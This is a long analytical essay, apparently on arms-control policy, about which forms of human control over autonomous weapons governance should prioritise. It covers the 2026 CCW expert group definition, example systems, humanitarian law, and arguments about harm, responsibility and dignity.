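# Which Forms of Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Should Governance Prioritise?

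## Autonomous weapons and the ways humans control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980. More than twenty other states later adopted it. The gun searches for an incoming missile, tracks it, fires and checks for a kill with no input from the crew during the engagement. Militaries have mostly used such guns against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects machine learning to change that, because it lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings.

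Most governments say that humans must stay in control of autonomous weapons, but they mean different things by this. A person can approve each attack or stand ready to stop one. Commanders can limit in advance where the weapon may operate and what it may attack. Engineers and lawyers can test and review the design before anyone uses it, and investigators can establish afterwards what the weapon did and who is responsible. If a rule requires "human control" without specifying which kind, whoever owns the weapon can choose.

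Much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty whose members decide by consensus. Members first met to discuss these weapons in 2014 and handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report containing elements for a possible future instrument. Paragraph 25 describes the weapons, and the other elements concern what states should do about them.

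### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service could still identify no single definition of autonomous weapons that everyone in the talks accepted. The US Department of Defense, in its Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "without human intervention". Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that, without intervention by its operator, "is capable of" identifying a target, selecting it, and engaging it "in a way that results in loss of life".

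None of the three definitions requires a weapon to decide for itself who the enemy is. People normally set a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, and the weapon then searches for matches. An operator might set it to look for a certain type of enemy vehicle, but which vehicles it hits depends on which ones drive past. The word "further" in the American definition reflects this sequence, in which a person acts first and the machine then takes over. Paragraph 25 differs from the other two definitions mainly in referring to loss of life, so it excludes a weapon that could only destroy empty equipment.

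Drafts of the definition have treated identification differently since 2019, when the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) agreed on autonomy in the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target, with any one of them apparently enough. A draft of November 2024 had "identify and/or select, and engage". By May 2025 the Chair had cut identification, reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version of the working draft, put it back. The wording affects which weapons the definition covers. Each function joined with "and" adds a condition that a weapon must meet, which gives states another way to keep their own weapons outside the definition. Sari thinks the connecting words matter less, because people write the target profile before launch and so neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automatic.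 In Sari's view, a useful definition has to be based on which tasks fall to the operator and which to the machine.

Paragraph 25 covers a wide range of weapons because it depends on what a weapon is "capable of". Shortly before adoption, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, read an understanding of those words into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that they apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the weapon's primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. On that reading, paragraph 25 covers a gun built to stop missiles if it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft. It also covers a weapon whose crew normally confirms every target, if the weapon has a mode that doesn't require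 confirmation. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, has a separate category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A weapon could fit that category because of its intended use and still fall under paragraph 25 because of what it can do.

The words "operating together" replaced an earlier requirement that the components be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch told delegations that the meaning was the same and that the new wording avoided a term they might understand differently. Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Under the old wording, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without the data. In a modern network, one sensor may spot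 a target, another may confirm it and a third node may fire, and these roles may change with the circumstances. Under the new wording, anything able to contribute to that process might count as a component, and states might have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the drafters intended this breadth, but does not call it a flaw.

In den Bosch's statement also covers who picks the target, which is its most useful part for the question of control. A June 2026 draft already excluded systems when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". In August, according to another United Nations transcript, delegations discussed adding "specific" before "group" as well. The Chair explained that, in the resulting text, a specific group is one that those people have themselves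 determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, whereas a class is a category within which the system determines which objects to attack. If a scout reports four tanks at a crossroads, a weapon whose crew sends it against those four falls outside paragraph 25. A weapon that searches for "any tank of this type in this valley" falls inside it, because that phrase describes a class, even though people wrote the description.

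This excludes ordinary homing missiles, since a missile that steers towards a target its crew has already picked does not choose among targets. The distinction gets harder to apply as the group of targets grows. Officers can identify a brigade spread over twenty kilometres as one formation on a map, but a weapon sent against it has to determine whether each vehicle belongs to the brigade. In den Bosch called the paragraph a working characterization, and Türkiye stated for the record that it leaves room for later understandings, so the issue may well be raised again.

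Decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides, fall outside all three definitions. Israel's Habsora, for instance, reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data and flags a match for an analyst. It does not release weapons, but Sari notes that this kind of automation can reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software has already found, and a person in that role may have little control.

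### Four example weapons

Ships' close-in missile defences, the best known of which is the Phalanx, are the oldest and least contested example. The Dutch peace organisation PAX gives two reasons for this in *Increasing Complexity* (2023). The operators are next to the weapon, so they understand its surroundings and can switch it off, and its target profile (an object flying in the sky) is simple enough for them to tell what might set it off. Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets within parameters set by its controller and does not select them by any reasoning of its own. That argument is difficult to sustain under the GGE's later text, because parameters set by a human are no longer enough to exclude a weapon from the definition.

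A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before striking. The Israeli-made Harpy, for example, targets radars. Its crew launches it towards a predefined area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without human confirmation. In the Chair's terms, it operates against a class of targets.

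The third example is a drone that a pilot steers by radio until jamming or terrain breaks the link, after which the drone's software completes the attack. Whether this is an autonomous weapon depends on what the pilot had done by then. If the pilot had already marked one particular truck, the pilot chose the target and the software only steers. If the software is allowed to look for another truck when the first one drives into a garage, the software is choosing a target from a class. A software setting can therefore determine whether a drone of a given model counts as an autonomous weapon.

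The last example is a swarm that attacks people, in which many small drones share sensor data, divide targets among themselves and strike people who match a profile. PAX lists such cooperating systems among the developments that make human control harder to maintain. The swarm is also an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, meaning one designed or used to attack people directly, and the ICRC (2026) wants states to prohibit all such weapons. The evidence on actual use is thin. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, with what it called a "fire, forget and find" capability, pursued retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. Sari points out that even if the account is accurate, it does not establish how much of the target selection happened on board.

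### One attack, from planning to assessment

Human control over the radar-hunting munition starts long before anyone launches it. Engineers decide what its receiver can detect and which signatures go into the library. Testers measure how often it mistakes one emitter for another, and government lawyers review whether their state may lawfully use it. They can all change what the weapon will later do, although none of them knows where it will fly.

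Planning comes next. In Sari's account of NATO doctrine, target selection is a long series of filters. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that may enter the process. The commander issues guidance, analysts locate and describe candidates, and reviewers check whether each one is a lawful military objective. Those that pass go onto a prioritised list, and the unit that carries out the strike must still positively identify the target immediately before it fires. For targets that turn up too late for this process, forces use a compressed version of the same steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess.

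A mobile radar that switches on briefly and then drives away may never be listed as an individual target, so planners approve a class of targets, such as two types of air-defence radar. They mark a search area on the map, set a time after which the munition must stop searching, and decide how many munitions to send. They also ask what else in the area might be transmitting and who lives nearby. An operator then launches the munitions.

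The crew of a Harpy makes no further decisions about the attack after launch. The munition circles, detects an emission, finds a match and dives. It compares signals in place of the positive identification that NATO doctrine expects of a tactical operator. A different design, with a radio link and a delay before the dive, would let a person confirm the target or call off the attack after the weapon finds a match. After the strike, people can assess the damage, recover any data the weapon transmitted, and ask why it struck a particular emitter and who should be held responsible if it was the wrong one.

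### The three rules any attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the expected harm excessive.

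All three bind people. Article 36, a British non-profit named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, emphasises this in its 2016 background paper *Key elements of meaningful human control*. On this account, a machine instructed to strike the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle applies no law. It runs a process whose results a commander has to foresee when judging whether the attack is legal. The law requires that judgement for each "attack", which can include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 worries that autonomy will expand what counts as one attack. If one attack came to mean everything a weapon does over a province in a week, a commander could formally satisfy the law with a single broad judgement at the start, even though individual strikes would have been illegal if judged separately.

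Lawyers also disagree about when the duty to verify must be met. By Sari's account, the ICRC's view is that the operator must complete verification before launch. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, and when a weapon searches for targets within a class, nobody knows which object it will attack until it finds one. On this view, part of the duty remains after launch. Either a person must still be there to meet it, or the machine's matching must count as part of verification. The second option is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If Sari is right, limits that a commander sets before launch cannot fulfil the whole duty on their own.

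### Five forms of control

Human control during an attack takes five forms, which differ in when people can act and in what happens if the responsible person does nothing.

| Form | Definition | When a person acts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No attack happens until a human authorises that particular target | Between selection and strike | No attack |
| Veto | The weapon attacks unless a supervising human stops it | Between selection and strike, or during a series of strikes | The attack goes ahead |
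| Advance limits | Restrictions on target types, area, duration and number of attacks, set before activation | Planning and launch | The weapon does whatever its design allows |
| Design control | Specification, testing and legal review before forces field the weapon | Development and procurement | Forces learn the weapon's faults in combat |
| After-action review | Recording, investigating and assigning responsibility for what the weapon did | After the strike | Nobody answers for errors, and they may recur |

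Approval and veto can look the same from outside, with the same operator at the same screen, but they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond in time. If the operator is distracted, the link breaks or the decision comes two seconds late, the attack can proceed under veto but not under approval.

When a person approves every target, a weapon is not attacking without intervention, so a rule requiring approval in every case would in effect ban the autonomous use of weapons. The rule would still apply to some weapons, because paragraph 25 covers weapons according to what they can do, and a weapon with an approval mode may also have a mode that doesn't require approval.

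Advance limits and design control partly overlap. Choosing the signatures in the Harpy's library is a matter of design, but if a commander can switch off all but two of them for a particular mission, that is an advance limit. A commander setting a limit for one operation can take account of a nearby hospital, which an engineer fixing the same parameter years earlier could not. Design control still determines whether the commander's limits will hold, because a weapon that loses its position when its navigation is jammed may not stay inside a boundary set on a map.

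After-action review cannot prevent harm in the attack under review, but it counts as control because it shapes later attacks and because people who expect an investigation may plan more carefully. It depends on the other forms of control, especially design, since investigators can only examine what the weapon recorded. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists design and development, predictability, and traceability among the references that states removed from the final version of the GGE report in the last round of negotiations.

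### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists more often describe control by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and striking. A human "in the loop" must authorise each strike (approval). A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene (veto). When the human is "out of the loop", the weapon needs no authorisation and nobody can stop it.

Phrases such as "out of the loop" describe human control only at the moment just before a strike. That covers most of what matters for a weapon like the Phalanx, whose crew is a few metres away, but it leaves out advance limits, design control and after-action review. For example, a munition allowed to search two square kilometres of empty sea for ten minutes and one allowed to search a city for a day are both "out of the loop", although the people who launched the first have a far better idea of what it will hit.

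The phrases also don't indicate how carefully the human makes a decision, or how much that decision covers. An officer is in the loop whether they have studied a target for an hour or accepted the software's suggestion without reading it. A person might authorise an attack on a single vehicle, or a swarm's whole sortie against several hundred people, and call either one approval. Under the definition in the table, only the first qualifies, because approval applies to a particular target. Authorising the sortie is a decision to launch, and any control it provides comes from the limits set on the sortie.

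### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", originally followed by "over individual attacks", and it has dominated the debate since. The group's 2016 paper derives the phrase from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without any real awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and "meaningful" refers to the requirement that it be substantial.

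The group deliberately left the threshold undefined. When critics called the word vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be equally vague until states spelled out what control consists of. It offered the phrase to structure that discussion. The phrase worked as a diplomatic device, and by 2016 states had used it in statements at the CCW and AI researchers had used it in an open letter.

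Article 36 proposed several elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the weapon and the place where it will operate. There should also be timely human judgement, the potential for timely intervention, and a framework of accountability. Each of the five forms of control has some basis in this list. The paper treats the elements as cumulative and expects a sufficient level of each, but it does not define what is sufficient or how much of one element could make up for a lack of another. A government that relies on careful testing and one that requires a person to fire every shot can therefore both claim to provide meaningful human control, and the phrase gives no basis for choosing between them.

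Ten years later, states still differ on the same point. The GGE report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that this does not mean constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. The following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that human control was an important element in complying with the law and that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states.

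## What human control is meant to protect

A government needs to know what human control is for before it can choose sensibly between forms of it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, derive three roles for the human from objections to autonomous weapons. The first is a "fail-safe actor", who helps to prevent a malfunction from ending in an attack on civilians, whom the law protects. The second is an "accountability attractor", placed where the law can assign responsibility, because somebody must answer for violations. The third is a "moral agency enactor", who takes decisions about people's lives because a machine is not a moral agent and should not take them.

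One person can fill all three roles, but the reasons for them are separate and do not always favour the same kind of control. To distinguish these reasons, suppose tests have proved that an autonomous weapon makes 10 wrongful strikes, meaning strikes that hit people or things the law protects, in every 1,000 attacks, half as many as trained soldiers sent on the same missions. Any reason for human control that would not apply to this weapon is really a reason for wanting accurate weapons.

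### Preventing unlawful harm

The argument from harm starts from an attacker's duty to spare civilians, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. On this view, recognising these people takes an understanding of context that machines lack. A person who can check or stop an attack will catch some of the machine's mistakes, so removing that person means more unlawful deaths. Only the duty is a moral claim; the rest is a prediction about machines and the people who supervise them, which may be true for some weapons but not others.

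The prediction is most plausible for attacks on people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow notes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that a weapon targeting armed men would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and that in many parts of the world men carry rifles without taking part in any war. A soldier too badly wounded to fight may look the same to a sensor as one lying in ambush. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires knowledge of the wider battle. Sparrow doubted that a computer could do this without something close to human general intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens blanket claims about what computers cannot judge, but a weapon is still limited by what its own sensors can detect.

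Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), written for the UN, suggests that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the law's requirements, while one that had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He attributes soldiers' poor record largely to fear, anger, frustration and the wish to stay alive, none of which a robot has. A robot can take risks to confirm a target, or even hold its fire until someone shoots at it. It may also have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources. If such a machine errs less than people do, a person who overrules it will tend to make things worse. Heyns notes that some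 lawyers go further and argue that if states could build weapons that comply with the law better than soldiers, they might have a duty to use them.

Arkin's case rests on the total number of lives saved. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, instead base their defence of autonomous weapons on the risk of unjust death that a war imposes on civilians on the other side. They argue that using the weapons can be permissible only if this risk is lower than it would be with an entirely human attacking force, and as low as technology can make it.

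Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why each person's risk matters as well as the total. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut everyone's risk to 1 in a million, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That leaves 11 expected deaths, one in the large group and ten in the small one. The second policy saves more lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die, and they have good grounds to object. Simpson and Müller think civilians have no such complaint about a weapon that passes their test, because it makes them safer too, even if the attacker's own soldiers gain more by no longer being in danger.

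The imaginary weapon appears to pass, but an average error rate can hide a greater risk to some people. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but may not be able to tell tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Such a weapon could halve wrongful strikes overall while making the war more dangerous for farmers, who would then be in the position of Lenman's unlucky million.

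The number of attacks also matters. If a commander orders 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000 because the weapon puts no soldiers at risk, wrongful strikes rise from 20 to 30 even though the weapon errs half as often. The missions may change too. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, mentions the hypothesis that precision weapons have made armies reckless, because commanders who trust them use them over crowded cities where they should have held back. Testing a new weapon on the missions soldiers used to carry out would not show how it performs on riskier ones.

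Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations who gave written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, objects to using soldiers as the benchmark. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he worries that if soldiers' conduct gets worse, machines could get worse too and still meet that standard. Simpson and Müller's second condition addresses most of this worry, because it requires the lowest feasible risk however badly soldiers behave.

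That condition also shows when preventing harm calls for a human. If a supervisor would catch four of the weapon's ten wrongful strikes, and adding a supervisor is feasible, then using the weapon without one is wrong, even though it already does better than soldiers. Arkin's comparison is with soldiers who choose the targets themselves, so it doesn't count against adding a supervisor who can only approve or cancel the machine's choices. Such a supervisor cannot add wrongful strikes, but can still cause harm by blocking a strike that should have gone ahead, such as the interception of a missile heading for a crowded ship. Commanders may also take bigger risks because they expect the supervisor to catch any mistakes. Preventing harm can therefore be a reason to include a human or to leave one out, depending on whether the human lowers or raises the overall harm.

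### Responsibility and the "responsibility gap"

Even the imaginary weapon makes ten wrongful strikes in a thousand attacks, and someone should have to answer for them. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody could be held responsible for wrongful strikes by some weapons.

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

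The argument starts from the premise that a war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow regards this as a minimum of respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what the reasons were. There is also a practical side, since courts cannot punish war crimes if they cannot identify who committed them. Sparrow then goes through the candidates:

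- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. Once it has learned from experience, they can no longer predict or control its choices, and holding them responsible would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** sent the machine into battle, but the order did not determine which targets it chose.
- **The machine** is no use as a defendant, because punishing something means making it suffer, and nobody knows how to do that to a machine.

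If none of these will do, there is a responsibility gap, and using the weapon is unethical.

Commanders are already held responsible for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well, and a shell does not choose targets. Sparrow finds a closer parallel in child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not control, yet are too young to bear full responsibility for them. An army can still decide to hold the commander responsible, but it may then punish an officer for something the officer could not have prevented.

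This argument applies to fewer weapons than its fame might suggest. Sparrow wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray, and the radar-hunting Harpy has far less autonomy than the child soldier in Sparrow's analogy. He also granted that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for some time, but he expected armies to drop this requirement eventually as combat sped up and enemies attacked the communication links.

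Simpson and Müller deny that there is a responsibility gap even for the advanced machines. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and armed them, and its leader, Joseph Kony, can clearly be held responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is nearly but not quite competent to do it is negligent, whether that means arming a child or letting a learner drive alone. Leveringhaus similarly argues that commanders may not know what an autonomous weapon will do, but they know that it may do something unexpected, and by launching it they impose that risk on everyone nearby. They are responsible for imposing the risk, whether it is reasonable or reckless. States can also pay for wrongs they did not order. The United States compensated the Afghan victims of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base without permission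 and went on a shooting rampage.

On this view, a commander answers for the decision to take a risk. Simpson and Müller model this on civil engineering. An engineer must build a bridge to a required level of reliability, an inspector must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because one of them failed to do their part, that person is to blame, but nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood so rare that building for it was not worth the money. Military regulators could set a required level of reliability for weapons in the same way, and some civilian deaths would then be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller accept this result, which they call a "blameworthiness gap". Compensation may still be due, just as a drug company may owe it for a rare side effect even if it was not wrong to sell the drug.

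All ten of the imaginary weapon's wrongful strikes could fall into this gap. Everyone involved might have done their job, and the deaths would be a foreseen result of a reasonable decision. Some of the soldiers' twenty wrongful strikes would probably be crimes for which a court could convict a particular person. Whether this difference matters depends on why responsibility matters. If the purpose is to deter recklessness and get faults corrected, it is enough that someone answers for the risk. Test results help here, because an officer who has seen the error rate can't plead ignorance. But if relatives are owed a person's reasons for killing this particular individual, answering for the risk is not enough, and the complaint is then about dignity.

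Another way to close the gap is for someone to accept responsibility before the weapon is used. Heyns suggested making this a condition of use, along with recording every lethal strike and reviewing the footage afterwards. Investigators would then know who had accepted responsibility. Under existing law, though, commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to act. Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough for a similar rule to be fair. Enemark calls someone who takes the blame without being able to understand or intervene "a predesignated scapegoat". Punishing that person would also leave the cause of the error in place. Accepting responsibility in advance therefore means little unless the officer has enough information to judge the risk and the authority to refuse it.

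Wood gives an example of what an informed decision could look like. A commander who knows that an anti-tank weapon confuses tanks with farm machinery can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks may still be in the fields but farmers are unlikely to be. Wood calls a weapon used like this "will-extending", because it carries out what its user wants, as opposed to "will-offloading". The account assumes that users act in good faith, and it excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Those weapons are close to the machines that worried Sparrow, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Wood is right about weapons whose weaknesses their users know, but this doesn't solve Sparrow's problem for weapons whose weaknesses nobody can know in advance.

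### Dignity and the decision to kill

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) summarises a discussion among independent experts in August 2017 and adds the ICRC's own conclusions. It separates arguments about results from arguments about process. According to the process arguments, how a person dies matters as well as whether they die. On this view, killing someone requires a human to decide on it and take on the moral weight of the decision. A weapon that finds its own targets by matching a profile cannot make such a decision, and its operator doesn't know whom it will find. The person dies without any human having decided that they in particular should, which treats them as an object.

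According to Heyns, the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that IHL implicitly requires a human to decide on lethal force, so any death resulting from an automated decision is arbitrary. Heyns then asks whether it would be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He concludes that if it is, nothing else could justify using them. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council when presenting the report that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, 2013).

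According to the ICRC report, an operator who attacks one particular vehicle intends that specific attack, but one who launches a weapon against a class of targets has only a general intention. If the weapon kills soldiers, the explanation will be that they matched its target signature, but there may be no reason that justifies killing them in those circumstances. A human who saw them might have held fire even though they were lawful targets. The report finds these concerns most acute for weapons aimed directly at people and suggests that they might be grounds for ruling such weapons out.

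The usual objection is that soldiers have long killed without regard to the individual. Leveringhaus describes an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell might kill anyone there or nobody, and the only explanation for a particular soldier's death may be that he was a combatant in the wrong place. NATO pilots bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity or none of them do. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues similarly against Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to express respect for enemy combatants, and calls this distinction illusory.

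Simpson and Müller add that ideas of respect depend partly on convention. Nobody now thinks artillery is dishonourable, and they expect people to get used to robots as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. This argument is weaker than the comparison with the mortar. They may be right about how people will feel, but people can also get used to things that are wrong.

Artillery is a more effective comparison than mines, because hardly anyone wants to ban artillery, while someone who cares about dignity can simply agree that mines are wrong. The ICRC report itself treats landmines as a primitive way of handing over the decision to kill, since the soldiers who lay them do not know who will set them off or when. Sparrow, in *Killer Robots*, counts this among the reasons anti-personnel mines are immoral. States banned those mines in 1997, although the case for the ban rested mainly on the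 harm they did to civilians.

Leveringhaus's positive argument, which concerns the power to refuse, may answer the mortar comparison. Soldiers ordered to fire have often held back out of pity or mercy, and even the pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to release the bomb. Once an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall has selected a person, it will attack, and no one can then decide against it. This difference is real, but it concerns the attack as a whole, since the man at the mortar never considers the individuals in the trench. If dignity requires a human judgement about each person, artillery violates it too, along with much of modern warfare. A more modest requirement, that a human can still refuse the attack at about the time it happens, is easier to defend because it doesn't condemn most of what armies already do. Artillery meets this requirement, but a munition that has been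 searching alone for three hours does not.

Halving the error rate answers neither version of the objection. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) observe in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the objection doesn't depend on how sophisticated the technology is. But in the thought experiment, sending soldiers instead of the weapon means ten more wrongful strikes in every thousand attacks. Many of the victims would be civilians, while the human decision mainly respects the dignity of enemy combatants, since they are the people an attacker sets out to kill. A civilian could fairly ask why they should face twice the risk for the sake of combatants' dignity.

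Heyns's position does not allow dignity to be traded for lives saved. Leveringhaus allows it because enemy combatants have no right to mercy, even though showing it is better. Something is still lost when nobody can refuse to kill, so the weapon must save many lives to justify that loss. Leveringhaus's position seems better when those saved are civilians, who have done nothing to make themselves targets. Dignity is then still a serious reason for human control, especially when the weapon targets people, but saving enough lives can outweigh it.

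### What each reason requires, and where they conflict

Preventing harm requires whatever arrangement of people and machines leads to the fewest wrongful strikes, and doesn't require a human at any particular point. Responsibility requires an identifiable person who understands the weapon and the place where it will operate, and who is free to refuse. That person can fulfil this role at launch. Dignity requires a human decision closer to the strike. The strong view of dignity requires a decision about each person attacked, while the modest view requires only a decision about each attack.

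A ship's missile defence gun meets all of these fairly well. Its targets are incoming missiles, so there is usually no death for a human to consider, and a captain who switches it on knows roughly what it will do. If the crew had to approve each shot, they might be too late to save the ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini use such guns to show that banning all autonomy in targeting would be too strict, even though a ban would secure all three of their human roles.

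An attack on a tank can meet some of these requirements but not others. In an empty desert, a well-tested weapon might hit almost nothing but tanks, and an informed commander could answer for launching it. It would still kill the crews, and no human would have considered whether to spare them. The ICRC report notes that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside or nearby, and is therefore open to restricting some of these weapons too. Under the strong view of dignity, someone would have to make a judgement about each crew, which even a human gunner firing at a distant tank may be unable to do. Under the modest view, a radio link and someone willing to call off the attack would be enough.

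Responsibility and dignity can also conflict. Suppose an officer approves forty human targets in an hour from a screen. A human decides on each death, but the officer may know too little about each target to be fairly blamed for a mistake. Another officer who spends a day choosing where and when a weapon may search is much better informed and can properly answer for the result, but has made no judgement about any particular person. Requiring both kinds of decision means giving officers enough time to make both.

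Accuracy can also make responsibility harder to assign. The arrangement with the lowest error rate may be a network in which software combines data from dozens of sensors and many people contribute to each strike. Heyns doubted that any single person would understand how all the parts of even one autonomous weapon interact. A simpler weapon with a higher error rate might be easier for a commander to understand and answer for, but more civilians would die. In this case it makes sense to put accuracy first, as long as someone who knows the network's error rate has to approve its use, because civilians gain little from clear responsibility if it makes them more likely to be killed.

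Accuracy and dignity conflict most sharply when the targets are people and there is little time. There is no reason to leave out human approval if waiting for it would cause no additional deaths. But if the delay would let an enemy unit reach a village, requiring approval could get villagers killed. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that no single formula can cover every weapon and every use, and propose different levels of human control for different cases.

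## Approval and veto at the moment of attack

Approval and veto put a person closer to the strike than any other form of control. They can catch a machine's mistakes and ensure that a human considers each target, but this depends on what the operator can find out and do before the weapon fires. An operator who can stop a strike but can't tell a lawful target from an unlawful one does little more than delay the attack.

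### What makes an approval or veto real

In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) cites Peter Asaro's test that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person answers for it and has enough time to deliberate. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence weapons, Bode and Watts (2021) set similar requirements for operators, who must understand how the weapon picks targets and where it tends to fail, know what is going on around them, and be able to question the machine's output and abort the attack.

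These tests set four conditions. First, the operator needs evidence about the target that is independent of the machine's classification. The French company Thales promotes an infrared camera for its Crotale air-defence system by arguing that radar shows that something is flying, but the camera shows whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Second, the operator needs enough time to examine the evidence. Third, the operator needs to understand the system well enough to know what kinds of mistake it makes. Fourth, the operator needs the authority to refuse without penalty.

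Each condition is of little use without the others. Ten extra minutes don't help an operator who can see only the machine's symbol on a screen, and four seconds is too short to make use of a good camera. An officer who must justify every refusal in writing, but never an approval, has a reason to approve however good the information is.

If a condition is missing, an unlawful strike is more likely under veto than under approval, because the attack goes ahead if the operator hesitates. Veto also requires people to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work. According to Bode and Watts, this can fail because operators have so little to do that their attention drifts, or so much that they can't keep up.

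### Control without judgement

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, distinguishes control over a weapon from judgement about the use of force. It gives the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon and must approve each recommended strike, but does so by reflex and therefore exercises little or no judgement.

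The paper adds that automation can improve judgement, because an operator freed from basic tasks has more time to understand the wider situation. Taking control away from people can even serve their intentions better. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The United States therefore wanted states to focus on whether weapons carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and thought that the term "human control" could obscure the real difficulties.

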